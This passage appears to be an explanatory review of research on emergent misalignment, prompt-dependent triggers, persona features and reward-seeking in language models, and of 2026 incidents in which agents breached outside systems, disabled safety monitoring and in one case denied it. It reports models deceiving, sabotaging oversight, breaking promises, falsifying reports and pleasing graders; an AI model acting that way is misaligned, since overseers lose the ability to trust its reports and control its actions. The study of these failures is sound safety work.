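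The team included the prompt both when the model produced its answers and when the algorithm trained on them. When the team instead added the permission to finished records and fine-tuned a model on those, misbehaviour remained, especially in agent tasks.

OpenAI obtained a milder result from a similar cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not make a model broadly misaligned. Part of the difference may come from the measure, which used 44 chat prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. But the Anthropic models had also misbehaved in chat before their safety training, so reward hacking probably causes broader misalignment in some models than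 in others.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether misbehaviour can persist after a repair in a form that standard tests miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on programs with security flaws, which earlier work had shown to cause emergent misalignment. They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the bad training examples.

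In one experiment, they mixed the insecure programs with harmless, helpful conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | Code format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the good examples had made the models behave well in ordinary conversation, but the fault remained for prompts that looked like code. The same thing happened when GPT-4o was trained on a mixture in which a fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes. It answered plain questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

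Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the insecure code first and the good conversations afterwards, which is the order a company would use for a repair. After 10,000 good conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions and 0.41% in the code format, about ten times as many. They treat this as a failure that standard tests miss. But they asked three copies of the model each question 100 times, so 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, compared with roughly one for plain questions. Correcting the model afterwards seems to have removed nearly all of the fault, whereas diluting the bad data mostly hid it.

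Inoculation prompts can become triggers for misaligned behavior. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly while instructed to do so. Without instructions, it behaved well on general questions. With the training instructions restored, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training examples, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, a similar rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each answer. Anthropic's models also trained on their own answers and reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better for them. However, none of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's models.

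Some triggers are very hard to predict. In another experiment, the training instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and an instruction never to do so could bring the unwanted character back. Developers can add similar prompts to their evaluation suite if they know what the bad examples looked like, but they have little chance of guessing the trigger if they don't know that bad examples got into the data.

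### When a few hundred good examples are enough

Wang and colleagues provide the most hopeful evidence for retraining. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned across many subjects, but further fine-tuning on 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment. Good examples helped even when they were unrelated to ethics or safety.

To find out why a narrow training set had such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into separate features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested whether each one affected behaviour. The test changes the activity h at one layer of the model to

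h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction of the feature and α is the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ten features had a particularly strong effect. The most important one, which they call the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned when they strengthened it, and made the misaligned versions behave better when they weakened it.

This explains how a small correction could fix bad answers on such different topics. The separate mispredictions about medicine, money and politics shared one underlying fault, the persona, so examples that weakened it corrected them all. By contrast, each round of retraining taught the Go program KataGo to handle only some forms of the same trap.

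Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Changing a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in well-behaved models, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those pages did not reliably misalign it, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses with the same content did. The form of training examples can therefore matter as much as their subject. This may also apply to corrections, so examples of good agent behaviour may have to look like agent tasks.

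Two differences between the studies help reconcile the results of Wang and colleagues with those of the Anthropic team. Wang and colleagues usually tested their models with chat prompts, and Anthropic's safety training also succeeded on chat. The models Wang and colleagues used had also picked up the fault from a short course of fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than habits rewarded throughout a long period of reinforcement learning. Researchers could easily test this directly by taking a model that learned to cheat in a real training run, retraining it on 200 good examples, and testing it on agent tasks.

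### Models that learn to please the grader

An evaluation suite can also mislead because models can reach the same good score for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. If the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers and get the same score. Retraining can't correct the difference, because both models already earn the full reward.

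To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever makes it look good. They instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version, the documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

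gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a share is already close to 0% or 100%.

The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training went on. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

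They then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

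The formula above gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. The late version would look more honest than the early one in an evaluation where it assumed that honesty earned the reward, but it broke its promise in most cases when it assumed otherwise.

This problem differs from overuse of a test set, and fresh test questions don't solve it, because a model can infer that it is being graded and what the grader wants even from a question it has never seen. The problem also affects repairs. If developers train the model on cases where it lied, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn that graders check for lies in this kind of case. Either would improve its score on similar tests, but only learning to be honest would help where nobody is checking.

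Other explanations remain possible, such as later versions absorbing documents better, or reasoning for longer and so recalling them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined these and found none that accounted for the results. The late version also broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so believing that finishing the task is rewarded changed its behavior little. Most of the gap arose because it broke its promise less often when it believed that honesty is rewarded. This fits reward-seeking, but changing what the model expected its grader to reward also made it much more honest, at least in that situation.

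The method has had some independent checks. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and both shifted further towards the grader's preference than the original models did. On one question of coding style, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. But in three of four tests, the method failed to identify a model that the researchers had trained to please users. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and less certain.

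The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe a released model. However, Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Someone reading only the model's answers and reasoning would have missed these cases.

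### Remedies after the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents had acted against instructions or broken into other systems. In July, it said its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic later admitted similar incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under a new OpenAI disclosure policy, in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in October, describes four more, two of which the company rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened. Days later, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring during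 their tasks, and one of the agents then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The reported causes and remedies mostly concern the surroundings of the models:

| Incidents | Reported cause or remedy | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July | Operational mistakes gave agents online access | Permissions (cause) |
| July | Tasks were too hard or impossible, which led agents to cheat | Task design (cause) |
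| September | New process for reporting safety issues inside the company | Procedure (remedy) |
| October, monitoring | Stronger internal protections | Safeguards (remedy) |

Fried and Sabin (2026) report the September remedy in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Radar Digital (2026) reports the October one in *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms*. Neither remedy was retraining. Two cases are too few to show how OpenAI usually repairs its agents, and the company does retrain its browser agent to resist hostile instructions. But they fit the sycophancy case, in which OpenAI first gave the model new instructions and returned to the old version, and left changes to training for later.

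This order makes sense because closing an unintended route to the internet takes effect at once and works for every model in the same system. Retraining takes longer and requires a diagnosis, and Radar Digital reports that OpenAI does not fully understand why its agents interfered with the monitoring. However, the causes reported for July suggest a possible use for retraining. If agents cheat when a task is impossible, developers could include impossible tasks in training and reward agents for reporting that they cannot finish.

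Retraining agents not to interfere with a monitor is riskier. If the training penalises an agent whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty either by leaving the monitor alone or by disabling it before it raises one. Both earn the same reward, so engineers would need a separate record of the agent's actions, which the agent cannot alter, to tell which behaviour it had learned.
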